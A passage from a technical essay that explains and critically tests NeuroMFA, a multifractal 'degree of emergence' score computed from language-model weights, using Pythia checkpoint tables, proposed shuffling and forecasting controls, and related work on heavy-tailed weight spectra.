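$$D_i = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \big(\ln r_k - \overline{\ln r}\big)\big(\ln N_i(r_k) - \overline{\ln N_i}\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \big(\ln r_k - \overline{\ln r}\big)^2} = \frac{1.495}{2.209} \approx 0.68$$

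A neuron with more similar weights has a much steeper slope. With weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07, the distances are 11, 12.1, 13.5 and 15.3. The count still rises from 1 to 4, but over a much narrower range of distances, so the slope is about 4.1. A neuron's slope is therefore low when a few of its connections are much stronger than the rest.

The penalty also makes the slope depend slightly on the overall size of the weights. Doubling all four weights in the table halves every 1/|w| but leaves the added 1 unchanged, so the slope rises from 0.68 to 0.76. Without the penalty, it would be 0.58 in both cases. When weights are very small, 1/|w| is so large that the penalty hardly matters.

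### From neurons to a spectrum

The next step combines all the sampled neurons. For each neuron, the method divides N by the total number of neighbours T, giving the share of neighbours within the radius:

$$p_i(r) = \frac{N_i(r)}{T_i}$$

It then raises these shares to a power q and adds them up over the sampled neurons in all layers. This sum is the partition function:

$$Z_q(r) = \sum_i p_i(r)^q$$

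The researchers repeat the calculation for a range of values of q, a parameter that sets which neurons count most. A positive q gives more weight to neurons that have reached a large share of their neighbours at a given radius, and a negative q to those that have reached a small share.

If Z_q follows a power law in the radius, its exponent is the mass exponent τ(q):

$$Z_q(r) \sim \left(\frac{r}{d}\right)^{\tau(q)}$$

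where d is the largest radius. The method estimates τ(q) as the slope of ln Z_q against ln(r/d), using the same least-squares formula as before:

$$\tau(q) = \frac{\sum_k \big(\ln Z_q(r_k) - \overline{\ln Z_q}\big)\big(\ln \tfrac{r_k}{d} - \overline{\ln \tfrac{r}{d}}\big)}{\sum_k \big(\ln \tfrac{r_k}{d} - \overline{\ln \tfrac{r}{d}}\big)^2}$$

In practice, the program rounds distances to whole numbers first, and it ignores radii above an upper limit to save computation.

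A Legendre transform, which re-expresses a curve in terms of its slope, turns τ(q) into the spectrum:

$$\alpha(q) = \frac{d\tau(q)}{dq}, \qquad f(\alpha) = q\,\alpha(q) - \tau(q)$$

Each value of q gives one point (α, f) on the spectrum. The researchers then record the position of its peak and its width:

$$\alpha_0 = \arg\max_{\alpha} f(\alpha), \qquad w = \alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min}$$

For a single neuron, these formulas give no information beyond its slope. Z_q is p^q, so τ(q) is q times the slope, α equals the slope for every q, and f is 0. The spectrum of the neuron in the table above would be a single point at α = 0.68.

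With two neurons, the spectrum becomes a curve. Suppose neurons A and B each have 100 neighbours within the maximum radius d. Within a tenth of that radius, A has 10 neighbours and B has 1. Between these two radii, A's slope is 1 and B's is 2. The partition function is 2 at the full radius and 0.1^q + 0.01^q at a tenth of it, which gives the following spectrum.

| q | τ(q) | α(q) | f(α) |
|---|---|---|---|
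| −2 | −3.70 | 1.99 | −0.28 |
| −1 | −1.74 | 1.91 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.09 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 1.01 | −0.28 |

At q = 2, neuron A dominates the sum and α is close to A's slope of 1. At q = −2, neuron B dominates and α is close to 2. The curve peaks at α₀ = 1.5, and its width is 0.98. If both neurons had a slope of 1.5, the spectrum would be a single point at 1.5, with zero width.

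The partition function adds up the same neurons at every radius, so Z₀ is just the number of neurons, τ(0) is 0, and the curve's peak, at q = 0, has a height of 0. In the Cantor example, by contrast, the number of pieces grows as they get smaller, and the peak's height is the dimension of the whole set. Adding up the same neurons also makes α₀ the average of their slopes, provided that all of them are measured at the same radii and have at least one neighbour within each. In their slides, Xiao and colleagues call α₀ the dominant fractal dimension.

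The width depends partly on the range of q. In the two-neuron example, it is 0.98 for q from −2 to 2 but 0.82 for q from −1 to 1. Researchers can therefore compare widths between checkpoints only if they use the same range of q for all of them.

NeuroMFA extends a general method for networks from *Deciphering the generating rules and functionalities of complex networks* (Xiao, Chen and Bogdan, 2021). The older approach was to cover a network with boxes and count how many were needed at each box size. According to the 2021 paper, this fails on some real networks and on "small-world" networks, in which a few steps lead from any node to any other. Growing a separate box around each node avoids the problem.

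Xiao, Chen and Bogdan also compare the calculation to thermodynamics, with q as the temperature and α as the energy. They treat a peak in the rate at which α changes with q as a phase transition of the network. This differs from a phase transition during training, because q is a setting of the analysis that the researcher can vary while the network stays fixed. Even the two-neuron example has such a peak, at q = 0, where the sum shifts from mostly B to mostly A.

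### The degree of emergence

The final score compares the spectrum at training step t (an "epoch" in the papers) with the spectrum at initialization:

$$E = \frac{w(t)}{w(0)} \times \log\frac{\alpha_0(0)}{\alpha_0(t)}$$

The first factor is the change in width and the second is the shift of the peak. At step 0, the logarithm is zero and so is E. Suppose that a network starts with w = 0.5 and α₀ = 2.0, and that w later grows to 1.0 while α₀ falls to 1.6. With natural logarithms,

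$$E = \frac{1.0}{0.5} \times \ln\frac{2.0}{1.6} = 2 \times 0.223 \approx 0.45$$

The table shows how the score changes for other final values.

| w(t) | α₀(t) | Change in the spectrum | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | Wider, peak moves left | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | Same width, peak moves left | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | Same width, peak moves further left | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | Wider, peak stays in place | 0 |
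| 0.5 | 2.4 | Same width, peak moves right | −0.18 |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | Wider, peak moves right | −0.36 |

Xiao and colleagues chose the logarithm so that the sign of E indicates which way the peak has moved. E is negative if α₀ rises, as it did slightly in the smallest Pythia model they tested. A wider spectrum then makes E more negative, so widening raises the score only if the peak has moved left. A score of 0.45 can come from either a doubled width and a 20% fall in α₀ or an unchanged width and a 36% fall, so w and α₀ are more informative separately than combined in E.

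The formula for the degree of emergence includes no test scores or other measures of capability. Xiao and colleagues describe the degree of emergence as a structural proxy for emergent abilities, and they test whether it tracks those abilities by comparing it with benchmark results.

### Diversity and order

The formula reflects Xiao and colleagues' view that a self-organising system develops new patterns of interaction while becoming more orderly overall. They use the width of the spectrum to measure the new patterns and the position of its peak to measure the order.

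Width can be read as diversity because it is zero when every neuron has the same slope and grows as the slopes move apart. But it does not show whether the diversity is useful, or whether it came from learning or chance.

The researchers interpret a low α₀ as order partly because of an experiment in the 2021 paper. Xiao, Chen and Bogdan started with a regular ring of 1,000 nodes and 2,000 edges, then gradually moved edges to random positions. Every node in the regular ring has the same surroundings, so the spectrum was a single point at α ≈ 1. As the network became more random, the spectrum widened and α₀ rose to about 3. A leftward shift would therefore mean that a network is becoming less random.

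If that experiment were run backwards, turning the random network into a regular ring, α₀ would fall from 3 to 1 and the logarithm would be 1.10. But the width would fall to zero, so E would be zero too. A perfectly regular network therefore has the same E as an untrained one. E is highest for networks that combine a low α₀ with a wide range of slopes.

In a language model, every neuron in the graph connects to the whole next layer and only the connection strengths change, so order can't mean a regular arrangement of edges. A second demonstration, on a toy network of three layers with 32 neurons each, helps show what it does mean. Xiao and colleagues started with random weights and repeatedly strengthened those above the median while weakening those below it. They regard this as making the network more regular, and α₀ fell as they did it.

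The four similar weights from earlier show why. Multiplying the two larger weights by 1.5 and the two smaller by 0.5 gives 0.15, 0.135, 0.04 and 0.035. The neuron's slope drops from 4.1 to about 0.75 because its neighbours are now spread over a much wider range of distances. In a language model, a fall in α₀ therefore means roughly that a typical neuron's connections have become more unequal in strength. This inequality could be a sign of organisation if training has selected the connections that matter, but the formula would give the same result if the strong connections were in arbitrary places.

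Researchers differ in how they apply the words "regular" and "irregular" to these exponents. Xiao, Chen and Bogdan write that a higher α generally indicates more regularity, but they use a higher α₀ as a measure of a network's complexity. In the language-model papers, a higher α₀ means more irregularity. The calculation is the same, but the labels depend on what the researchers take the exponent to represent.

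### The comparison with brains

NeuroMFA is motivated by biology. Neuroscientists have studied how the fine structure of brain networks supports their functions, particularly in fruit flies and mice, and some describe the brain as a self-organising system. In their slides, Xiao and colleagues also cite the principle that a biological sequence predicts a structure and the structure predicts a function. They want to predict an artificial network's capabilities from its structure in the same way.

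This comparison draws partly on their own study, in which Xiao, Chen and Bogdan analysed wiring data from the fruit fly's visual system. Among three regions of the optic lobe, where most visual processing takes place, the lobula had the highest α₀ and the widest spectrum, followed by the medulla and then the lobula plate. The lobula connects to most of the other regions studied, while the lobula plate connects only to the lobula. They concluded that networks with more complex functions have both a higher α₀ and a larger spectrum width w.

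The fly study's result for the width agrees with the language-model work, but its result for α₀ is in the opposite direction, since the degree of emergence rises when α₀ falls. Both findings could still be true. The fly study compared different regions of one adult brain, whereas NeuroMFA follows a single network over time, and the link between a low α₀ and self-organisation might apply only to change within a network. In that case, the fly results would not be evidence that a falling α₀ accompanies new capabilities.

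NeuroMFA also uses the word "interaction" differently from neuroscience. It computes interactions from the model's stored weights, without running the model on any text. For attention, Xiao and colleagues use the fixed matrices that produce the queries, keys and values (the vectors a head uses to decide which earlier positions to read and what to copy from them). They leave out the attention pattern, which changes with every prompt, because they argue that the fixed matrices better reflect the trained model's structure.

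An interaction between two neurons therefore means the strength of the connection between them, whether or not they are ever active together. A large outgoing weight counts as a strong interaction even if the neuron is silent on almost all text, and two neurons whose activities rise and fall together do not count as interacting unless a path connects them. Liu and Wang's graph of digit-recognising networks instead linked neurons by correlated activity. Using only weights has the practical advantage that a checkpoint has the same spectrum, apart from small sampling differences, whatever text it is tested on. However, the spectrum cannot show which connections a model uses for a particular task.

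## What the multifractal evidence shows and which controls it lacks

Xiao and colleagues applied NeuroMFA to Pythia models of eight sizes, from 14M to 2.8B parameters. The two smallest, 14M and 31M, are smaller than any in the original series. In the larger models, the degree of emergence E rose during training along with scores on several benchmarks. However, in the published numbers the scores seem to start rising before E does, and a curve that depends only on the training step tracks the scores about as well as E does.

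### How the spectrum changed in Pythia

In the models above 100M, the spectrum shifted left until about step 35,000 and then stayed roughly in place. The leftward shift means α₀ fell, so a typical neuron's connections became more unequal in strength. The spectrum also widened, and its width w kept growing in the models up to 410M but levelled off around step 35,000 in the largest ones.

The estimate that E levelled off at step 35,000 is approximate. In Pythia 1B, E was 0.65 at step 23,000 and 0.72 at step 53,000, and the table has no values in between. E could have levelled off anywhere in those 30,000 steps, which cover 63 billion tokens.

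In the smallest models, the spectrum behaved differently. It moved slightly to the right at 14M, while at 31M it had moved slightly to the left by step 5,000 and changed little after that. Xiao and colleagues did not calculate E for these two models because they consider it meaningful only where there is self-organisation. This leaves out the models that could have tested E most severely. E would be negative at 14M, since α₀ rose. If that model's scores improved anyway, E and capability would have moved in opposite directions, whereas scores that stayed at chance would be good evidence for E.

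The method also assumes that the number of neighbours grows as a power of the distance. Xiao and colleagues tested this with R², the share of the variation on a log-log plot that a straight line explains. For individual neurons, the average R² was between 0.81 and 0.94 in the three models they report, and they describe anything above 0.7 as very strong. But the number of neighbours within a radius can only rise as the radius grows, so almost any set of weights fits a straight line fairly well. The four made-up weights in the worked example (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05) give an R² of 0.93, although four points are easier to fit than 64.

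In Pythia 1.4B, the average R² of the fit fell from 0.94 at step 2,000 to 0.86 at the end of training, as the model became more capable. Part of the change in α₀ might therefore come from neurons that no longer follow a power law, in which case their slopes are not dimensions.

Sampling error seems to be small. Up to step 5,000 in Pythia 1.4B, the variance of α₀ across the ten samples of neurons was at most 0.00034, a standard deviation of about 0.02. But all ten samples come from the same checkpoint of one run, so they don't show how much E would vary between training runs. The variance tables also probably contain a copying error. From step 10,000 onwards, the three largest models have exactly the same variances for α₀ and w as for α and f(α), even though these are different quantities.

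### E and the benchmark scores

The main comparison uses LAMBADA, where a model must predict a word from the wider context of a passage, and PIQA, where it chooses the more sensible way to do a physical task. According to Xiao and colleagues, E and both benchmark scores rose quickly until about step 15,000, then more slowly until about step 40,000, and then fluctuated around a stable level.

They also report results for other benchmarks. SciQ and ARC-Easy are multiple-choice science tests, LogiQA tests logical reasoning, and the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The table shows most of the published checkpoints for Pythia 1.4B.

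| Step | E | SciQ | LAMBADA | ARC-Easy | PIQA | LogiQA | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 512 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 13,000 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 23,000 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
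| 53,000 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 143,000 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Pythia 1B has the same LAMBADA score as Pythia 1.4B at each of the ten published checkpoints, although the two models differ on the other benchmarks, so at least one of the two sets of LAMBADA scores is probably wrong.

LogiQA and WSC scores did not follow E at all. LogiQA stayed just below 0.25, the score expected from random guessing among four options, so there was no capability for E to track. The WSC scores probably don't reflect a capability either. In Pythia 1B, the score was 0.63 at steps 0 and 512, and then 0.37 or 0.38 at every later checkpoint. Since 0.63 and 0.37 add up to 1, the model may have been giving the same answer to every question and then switched to the opposite answer.

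Xiao and colleagues conclude that these two benchmarks are of limited use and that researchers should study the model itself instead of relying on its scores. They are probably right about the benchmarks, but these results also show that E can rise to its usual level without the model gaining a particular capability. Logical reasoning never appeared in these models, so a developer who saw E rise could not tell from it whether that capability was about to appear.

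### Whether E rises before the scores

Xiao and colleagues report that E and the scores moved in parallel, but do not measure any lead time between them. Readers can estimate which rose first from the paper's tables. The next table shows how much of its total rise between step 0 and step 143,000 each measure had completed at four checkpoints.

| Model | Measure | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 13,000 | Step 23,000 |
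|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | E | 0% | 32% | 75% | 92% |
| | SciQ | 38% | 75% | 89% | 92% |
| | ARC-Easy | 19% | 50% | 69% | 78% |
| | PIQA | 24% | 41% | 76% | 76% |
| Pythia 1.4B | E | 1% | 44% | 63% | 79% |
| | SciQ | 33% | 72% | 94% | 95% |
| | ARC-Easy | 17% | 47% | 72% | 78% |
| | PIQA | 20% | 45% | 75% | 80% |

At step 1,000, SciQ had completed at least a third of its rise in both models, while E had barely moved. If onset means reaching 10% of the total rise, SciQ's onset is at step 1,000 and E's is at step 3,000. The checkpoints just before these are steps 512 and 1,000, so E's onset came between zero and 2,488 steps after SciQ's, a lag of up to 5.2 billion tokens.

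In Pythia 1B, E moved ahead of ARC-Easy and PIQA later in training, but only because it levelled off sooner. By then the model had already acquired most of both capabilities, so E's lead would not have helped anyone anticipate them.

E rose well before some slower gains. Pythia 1.4B first scored above 0.25 on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, at step 73,000. E had started to rise 70,000 steps earlier and had almost stopped changing by step 53,000, so nothing in its curve indicated that the score would pass 0.25 at step 73,000. Any quantity that rises early in training would also precede this gain.

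More closely spaced checkpoints would make the order of the early changes clearer. The benchmark tables jump from step 1,000 to step 3,000, and the variance tables from step 1,000 to step 5,000. Much of the early change happened in these gaps, probably including the formation of induction heads. Pythia has public checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 4,000, and E requires only the weights, so anyone could fill in the missing values with little compute.

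Plotting w and α₀ separately would also show whether the width, w, changes first, which E can't show because it stays near zero until α₀ moves. The variance tables contain a hint of an earlier change. In Pythia 1B, the variance of w across samples was 40 times as high at step 1,000 as at step 512, and had fallen back by step 5,000. There were smaller peaks at step 1,000 in the 410M and 1.4B models, but none in the 2.8B model. With ten samples per checkpoint, this may be partly noise, and SciQ scores had already risen by step 1,000 anyway.

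### Correlation between curves that both rise

In their slides, Xiao and colleagues credit E with "Predictability + New Information". Their evidence is that E correlates with the scores, but almost any series that rises quickly at first and then levels off will also correlate with them. For example, two made-up series (0, 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and 0, 2, 5, 7, 8) have a correlation of 0.96 because both go up. The changes from one value to the next (4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 2, 3, 2, 1) have a correlation of only 0.40 because the two series rise fastest at different times.

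The same problem affects Pythia. The curve 1 − e^(−t/τ) depends only on the step t, not on the model. With τ = 5,000, the value from the earlier example about logarithmic axes, it correlates with the scores of Pythia 1.4B about as well as E does.

| Benchmark | Correlation with E | Correlation with the step-only curve |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PIQA | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.99 | 0.98 |
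| SciQ | 0.95 | 0.97 |

These correlations use all ten published checkpoints. Since τ was not chosen to fit the scores, the comparison does not favour the step-only curve. A correlation of 0.99 with LAMBADA is therefore poor evidence that E contains information beyond how long the model has trained.

Correlating the changes between checkpoints is a harder test, and E does somewhat better on it. Changes in E correlate with changes in LAMBADA at 0.89, compared with 0.73 for the step-only curve. For SciQ, the correlations are 0.63 for E and 0.64 for the step-only curve. However, there are only nine intervals, of very different lengths, and E and both scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 3,000. Without that interval, E's correlation falls to 0.63 for LAMBADA and 0.16 for SciQ. The LAMBADA result is worth following up with more checkpoints, and with scores that are certain to belong to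 the right model.

### Comparisons between models

A better test is to compare models at the same training step and check whether those with a higher E are more capable. At step 512, E is low at every model size. Xiao and colleagues report that by step 53,000, E increases with the logarithm of model size, as do scores on PIQA, LAMBADA and ARC-Challenge.

Their tables show an exception. Pythia 1B has a higher E than Pythia 1.4B at all six published checkpoints from step 13,000 onwards (0.72 against 0.65 at step 53,000), yet Pythia 1.4B scores higher on ARC-Easy and PIQA each time. One reversal doesn't rule out a trend across several sizes, but E ranks these two models in the wrong order at the same number of training steps.

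Besides size, the Pythia models also differ in maximum learning rate and in the number and width of their layers, any of which could affect how unequal the weights become. The maximum learning rate was 0.0006 at 160M, 0.0003 at 410M and 1B, 0.0002 at 1.4B and 0.00016 at 2.8B. The 1B model's higher learning rate might explain why its E is higher than the 1.4B model's, but testing this would require training the same model at several learning rates.

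This problem has affected fractal measures before. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) reported a correlation between the fractal dimension of a network's path through weight space during training and its generalization gap, the difference between its performance on training data and on new data. The dimension is computed using persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points at every scale. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) re-examined the correlation in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* and found that it was confounded by differences in hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training.

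Confounding of this kind can create a correlation by itself. If raising the learning rate lowers both the dimension and the gap, the two will correlate across runs with different learning rates, even if the dimension doesn't predict the gap among runs with the same learning rate. Tan and colleagues also found that the dimension failed to predict generalization in networks trained from poor initial weights. Their study concerns a different fractal measure and outcome, so it does not refute NeuroMFA. But E needs the same checks, because it has been compared across training steps and model sizes, both of which affect capability by themselves.

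### Other data and other architectures

Xiao and colleagues calculated E for the 160M and 1.4B Pythia models trained on the original Pile and on its deduplicated version, which allows a comparison at the same model size and training step. E started to rise at the same step with both datasets, then rose slightly faster in the models trained on the original. They link this difference to the amount of text in the datasets. The deduplicated set has 207 billion tokens, so a 300-billion-token run goes through it about one and a half times.

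Repetition of the deduplicated text can't explain a difference early in training, because at 2.1 million tokens per step the model doesn't start to repeat that text until about step 99,000, long after E has levelled off. The content of the text might matter, or the difference might be no larger than that between two random seeds. The shared starting point is equally ambiguous, since these models also have the same architecture and training schedule.

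In the test closest to an intervention, Xiao and colleagues damaged a trained BERT-large, an older language model with 336 million weights, by continuing to train it on a mixture of 20% Wikipedia text and 80% random data. The model got worse at reading comprehension and at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and E tracked the decline. E therefore does not simply rise with the number of training steps, but it may not be responding to the loss of capability in particular, because training on random data changes the weights in many ways at once. A useful comparison would be a model whose weights changed by the same amount while it kept its abilities.

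The results for image models are harder to interpret. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a lower E than a Pythia model of equal size. Two image classifiers did not develop a stable pattern. ResNet-18 had no regular bell-shaped spectrum, and the spectrum of ResNet-152 moved left and right irregularly. Xiao and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks, such as these classifiers, may not produce emergent abilities comparable to those of transformers.

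This conclusion is circular because it relies on E to identify which networks have emergent abilities, without an independent measure of those abilities. ResNets learn to recognise objects in photographs, which an untrained network cannot do. If E does not rise while they learn, either a capability can emerge without an increase in E, or values of E are not comparable across architectures.

### Shuffling the connections

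A shuffling control would test whether E depends on which pairs of neurons are strongly connected. This control is derived here from the formulas, and Xiao and colleagues did not run it. It assumes that each neuron's neighbours are all in the next layer.

Take a neuron i and randomly reassign its outgoing weights among its targets. Do this separately for every neuron. Each neuron keeps the same set of weights, and its distances are 1/|w| + 1, so it also keeps the same set of distances. The number of neighbours within any radius is therefore unchanged:

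$$\{|w'_{ij}|\}_j = \{|w_{ij}|\}_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad N'_i(r) = N_i(r) \ \text{for every } r$$

Every later quantity, including the partition function, the spectrum and E, depends on the weights only through these counts, so E is exactly the same after the shuffle.

The computation is not. Suppose neurons A and B, with activities a and b, connect to neurons X and Y.

| | Input to X | Input to Y | Distances from A | Distances from B |
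|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5a + 0.1b | 0.1a + 0.5b | 3 and 11 | 3 and 11 |
| After swapping B's weights | 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.1a + 0.1b | 3 and 11 | 3 and 11 |

Before the swap, X responds mainly to A and Y mainly to B. Afterwards, both receive a multiple of a + b, so later layers no longer receive separate information about A's and B's activity. Doing this throughout a trained language model would almost certainly make it produce nonsense, but E would stay the same.

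The result is exact for the full graph, and for a sampled graph if one shuffles among the sampled targets. Shuffling the full model and then sampling may produce small differences, because all the neurons in a layer share the same 64 sampled targets.

The assumption about neighbours matters more, because the paper's appendix includes a procedure for estimating distances across several layers. If the published results include neighbours several layers away, shuffling would change some of the distances and might change E. The public code should show which version produced the results.

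One can also change E without changing the computation. An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and later multiplies the result by an output matrix. Rotating the value matrix and applying the opposite rotation to the output matrix changes the individual weights, but the two rotations cancel, so the head produces the same output for every text. For example, rotating the pair of weights 0.5 and 0.1 by 45 degrees gives 0.28 and 0.42, and the slope for a neuron with just these two connections rises from 0.53 to 2.3. Rotating many heads this way would generally change the spectrum without changing the model's capabilities.

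Despite these arguments, E could still be a practical indicator of capability, because it measures how unequal the weights are and training may reliably make them more unequal as a model learns. However, the next-layer version of E can't show that neurons have organised their interactions, since it ignores which neurons interact.

Xiao and colleagues report a simpler statistic that also distinguishes large from small models, the distribution of each neuron's average distance to its neighbours. During training, this distribution moved towards shorter distances and developed a heavier tail in Pythia 1.4B, while in the 14M model it became more spread out. The shuffle doesn't change this statistic either. Researchers could test whether E predicts anything that these averages do not.

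### How other fields use shuffled data

Researchers who apply multifractal analysis to time series often shuffle the data. Shuffling daily temperatures, for example, keeps every value but removes any dependence of one day on another. Researchers disagree about how to interpret any multifractality that remains. *Fractal and Multifractal Time Series* (2008) distinguishes multifractality due to long-range correlations, which shuffling removes, from multifractality due to a broad distribution of values, which remains after shuffling.

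*Genuine multifractality in time series is due to temporal correlations* (2022) rejects the second kind, attributing the broad spectra that remain after shuffling to small samples of heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are relatively common. *Disentangling sources of multifractality in time series* (2025) also finds that heavy tails cannot produce multifractality without correlations. *Persistence without Multifractality in Tropical Atlantic SST Indices* (2026), a study of sea temperatures, uses the spectrum's width after shuffling as a floor and counts only the width above it as genuine.

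By this stricter standard, none of the width in the next-layer version of NeuroMFA would count as evidence of organised interactions, because all of it remains after shuffling. The standard may not transfer directly, since weights have no order in time. But the idea of a floor still applies to the formula for E, which divides the width by its value at step 0.

An untrained network has no learned structure, but its spectrum still has some width. If all the initial weights came from the same distribution, the neurons would differ only by chance, and sampling more connections per neuron would shrink those differences. The initial width w(0) would then get smaller and E larger, although the model had not changed. This effect would be limited if the scale of the initial weights differed between layers. The appendix lists samples of 32, 64 and 128 neurons per layer, so researchers could check how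 strongly E depends on the sample size.

*Disentangling sources of multifractality in time series* pairs the shuffled series with one that keeps the order of the data but changes the distribution of values. An equivalent control for networks would keep the ranking of each neuron's connections from the end of training but replace their strengths with those from step 0, so that the strongest connection gets the largest initial weight, and so on. In the next-layer version, E would return to exactly zero, even though the network would keep its learned pattern of strong and weak connections.

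### Tests that could show whether E adds information

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown correlation, not causation. No independent replication is known, which matters because each Pythia result comes from a single training run per model and dataset.

To show that E helps to forecast capabilities, researchers would have to compare forecasts made with and without it. Let A be the score on a task, L the pretraining loss and Δ the number of steps to look ahead. They could fit two models:

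$$\hat{A}_{t+\Delta} = g(t, L_t, A_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{A}_{t+\Delta} = h(t, L_t, A_t, E_t)$$

E adds information only if the second model makes smaller errors on training runs it was not fitted to. Holding out individual checkpoints isn't enough, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are so similar that a flexible model could fill in the missing scores from the scores on either side.

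Researchers could use the repeated runs in *PolyPythias* to fit the forecasts on five seeds and test them on the other five. They could also remove the shared trend by comparing seeds at the same size and step, to see whether those with a higher E have higher scores. Training was mostly stable across seeds, so these differences may be small, and the few unstable runs could be the most informative. In those runs, the step count keeps rising while the scores do not, so a measure of capability should follow the scores.

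The same data would show how often E gives a false alarm. Researchers would need to choose a threshold in advance, apply it to every run, and count the cases where E crossed it but the capability did not follow, and the cases where the capability appeared first. They should include the smallest models and benchmarks like LogiQA, where the capability may never appear.

A causal claim would require intervening during training. For example, researchers could add a small penalty that discourages unequal weights, which should keep E low, and compare that run with an ordinary one at the same pretraining loss. If the capability appeared at the same loss in both runs, the model would not need a high E to acquire it. If it appeared later in the penalised run, unequal weights might be part of the cause, but researchers would first have to check that the penalty had not simply made training worse.

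## Weight spectra, loss-surface complexity and the geometry of representations

The degree of emergence summarises a whole model without identifying any particular circuit. Other statistics do the same by measuring how strongly each weight matrix stretches its inputs, how many changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected, and how many dimensions the hidden states use. Their mathematics is better developed than NeuroMFA's, and researchers have computed all three at successive stages of training.

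### Singular values and the random baseline

A weight matrix W turns the vector from one layer into a vector for the next. Singular value decomposition splits this operation into separate directions:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The matrix sends an input along the direction vᵢ to an output along uᵢ and multiplies the input's length by the singular value σᵢ. If σᵢ is zero, the matrix maps inputs along vᵢ to zero. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and the spectrum is the distribution of either the singular values or these eigenvalues.

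Unlike the next-layer version of NeuroMFA, the spectrum depends on which neurons are strongly connected to which. In the earlier example, where neurons A and B fed X and Y, the matrix has singular values of 0.6 and 0.4. Swapping B's weights changes them to 0.72 and 0, because both outputs then depend only on a + b. Rotating an attention head's value matrix, which changed NeuroMFA's slopes without changing the computation, leaves the singular values unchanged.

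Random-matrix theory provides a baseline for an untrained network. Suppose the entries of a large matrix are independent, with a variance of one divided by the number of rows. The eigenvalues of WᵀW then follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which ends abruptly at

$$u_{\pm} = \left(1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma}\right)^2$$

where γ is the number of columns divided by the number of rows. For a square matrix the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 4, and for one with four times as many rows as columns they lie between 0.25 and 2.25. The average is 1 in both cases. An eigenvalue of 30 would be a clear sign that the weights are no longer independent.

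Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney observed that training gives the distribution a heavy tail. In their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, which Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, summarise, correlations learned during training make the large eigenvalues follow a power law,

$$\rho(u) \propto u^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for } u > u_0$$

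where a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, a tenth of the eigenvalues in the tail are more than ten times u₀. With α = 4, only one in a thousand is. The individual weights don't have to be unusually large for this to happen. If they are not, shuffling all the entries of the matrix should bring the spectrum back close to the random baseline, so the tail reflects how the weights are arranged.

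The fitted exponent and related quantities predicted accuracy well among image classifiers of the same family. Computing them requires no training or test data, which makes them attractive for studying models whose developers keep the data secret.

### Power-law tails in language models

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-weight models with the OLMo 2 architecture on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They also examined Ai2's models trained on trillions of tokens. By 20 billion tokens, the attention heads' spectra had begun to form a power-law tail, as the theory predicts. From 100 billion tokens, these spectra became more irregular, with isolated large values and several narrow peaks that a power law does not describe. The MLP matrices' spectra kept a simple tail throughout, but a power law fitted it less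 well as the models trained on more text and scored higher on language benchmarks.

Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail is necessary but not sufficient for performance to improve. The tail is not sufficient, because it had formed by 20 billion tokens and the differences in quality came later. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker, because it is only that every trained model had a tail. To establish this, researchers would have to suppress the tail during training and see whether the scores still rose.

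The experiment can't show whether the tail forms before early capabilities do, because it has no measurements between initialization and 20 billion tokens. Pythia reaches 20 billion tokens at about step 9,500, after most of its improvement on SciQ.

Another experiment suggests that a model can gain a capability without any useful change in its spectrum. Borodin and colleagues continued training a model on mathematical text, which raised its scores on the GSM8K maths problems. The singular values hardly moved, so a developer watching only the spectrum would have missed the gain. Restoring the old singular values in the adapted model left its quality unchanged, so the improvement came from changes in the directions uᵢ and vᵢ. However, this stage used a low learning rate that fell to zero, and singular values may matter more in early pretraining, when the weights change much faster.

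The irregular spectra might still indicate how readily a model will learn something new. GSM8K scores were similarly low regardless of how long the models had been pretrained, but after training on the same amount of mathematical text, the models with longer pretraining and more complex spectra scored higher. Longer pretraining also lowers the loss, so the comparison doesn't show that the spectrum improves on predictions made from the loss alone.

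### A Bayesian explanation of the tails

Wilson and colleagues, who include Mahoney, try to explain why tails track quality at all. They start from the Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to its training data when one averages over possible weights. Lower is better. For a network that fits its training data exactly, they show that the part that differs between models can be computed from the final layer's weights alone. If uᵢ are the m eigenvalues of that layer's WᵀW, the formula is

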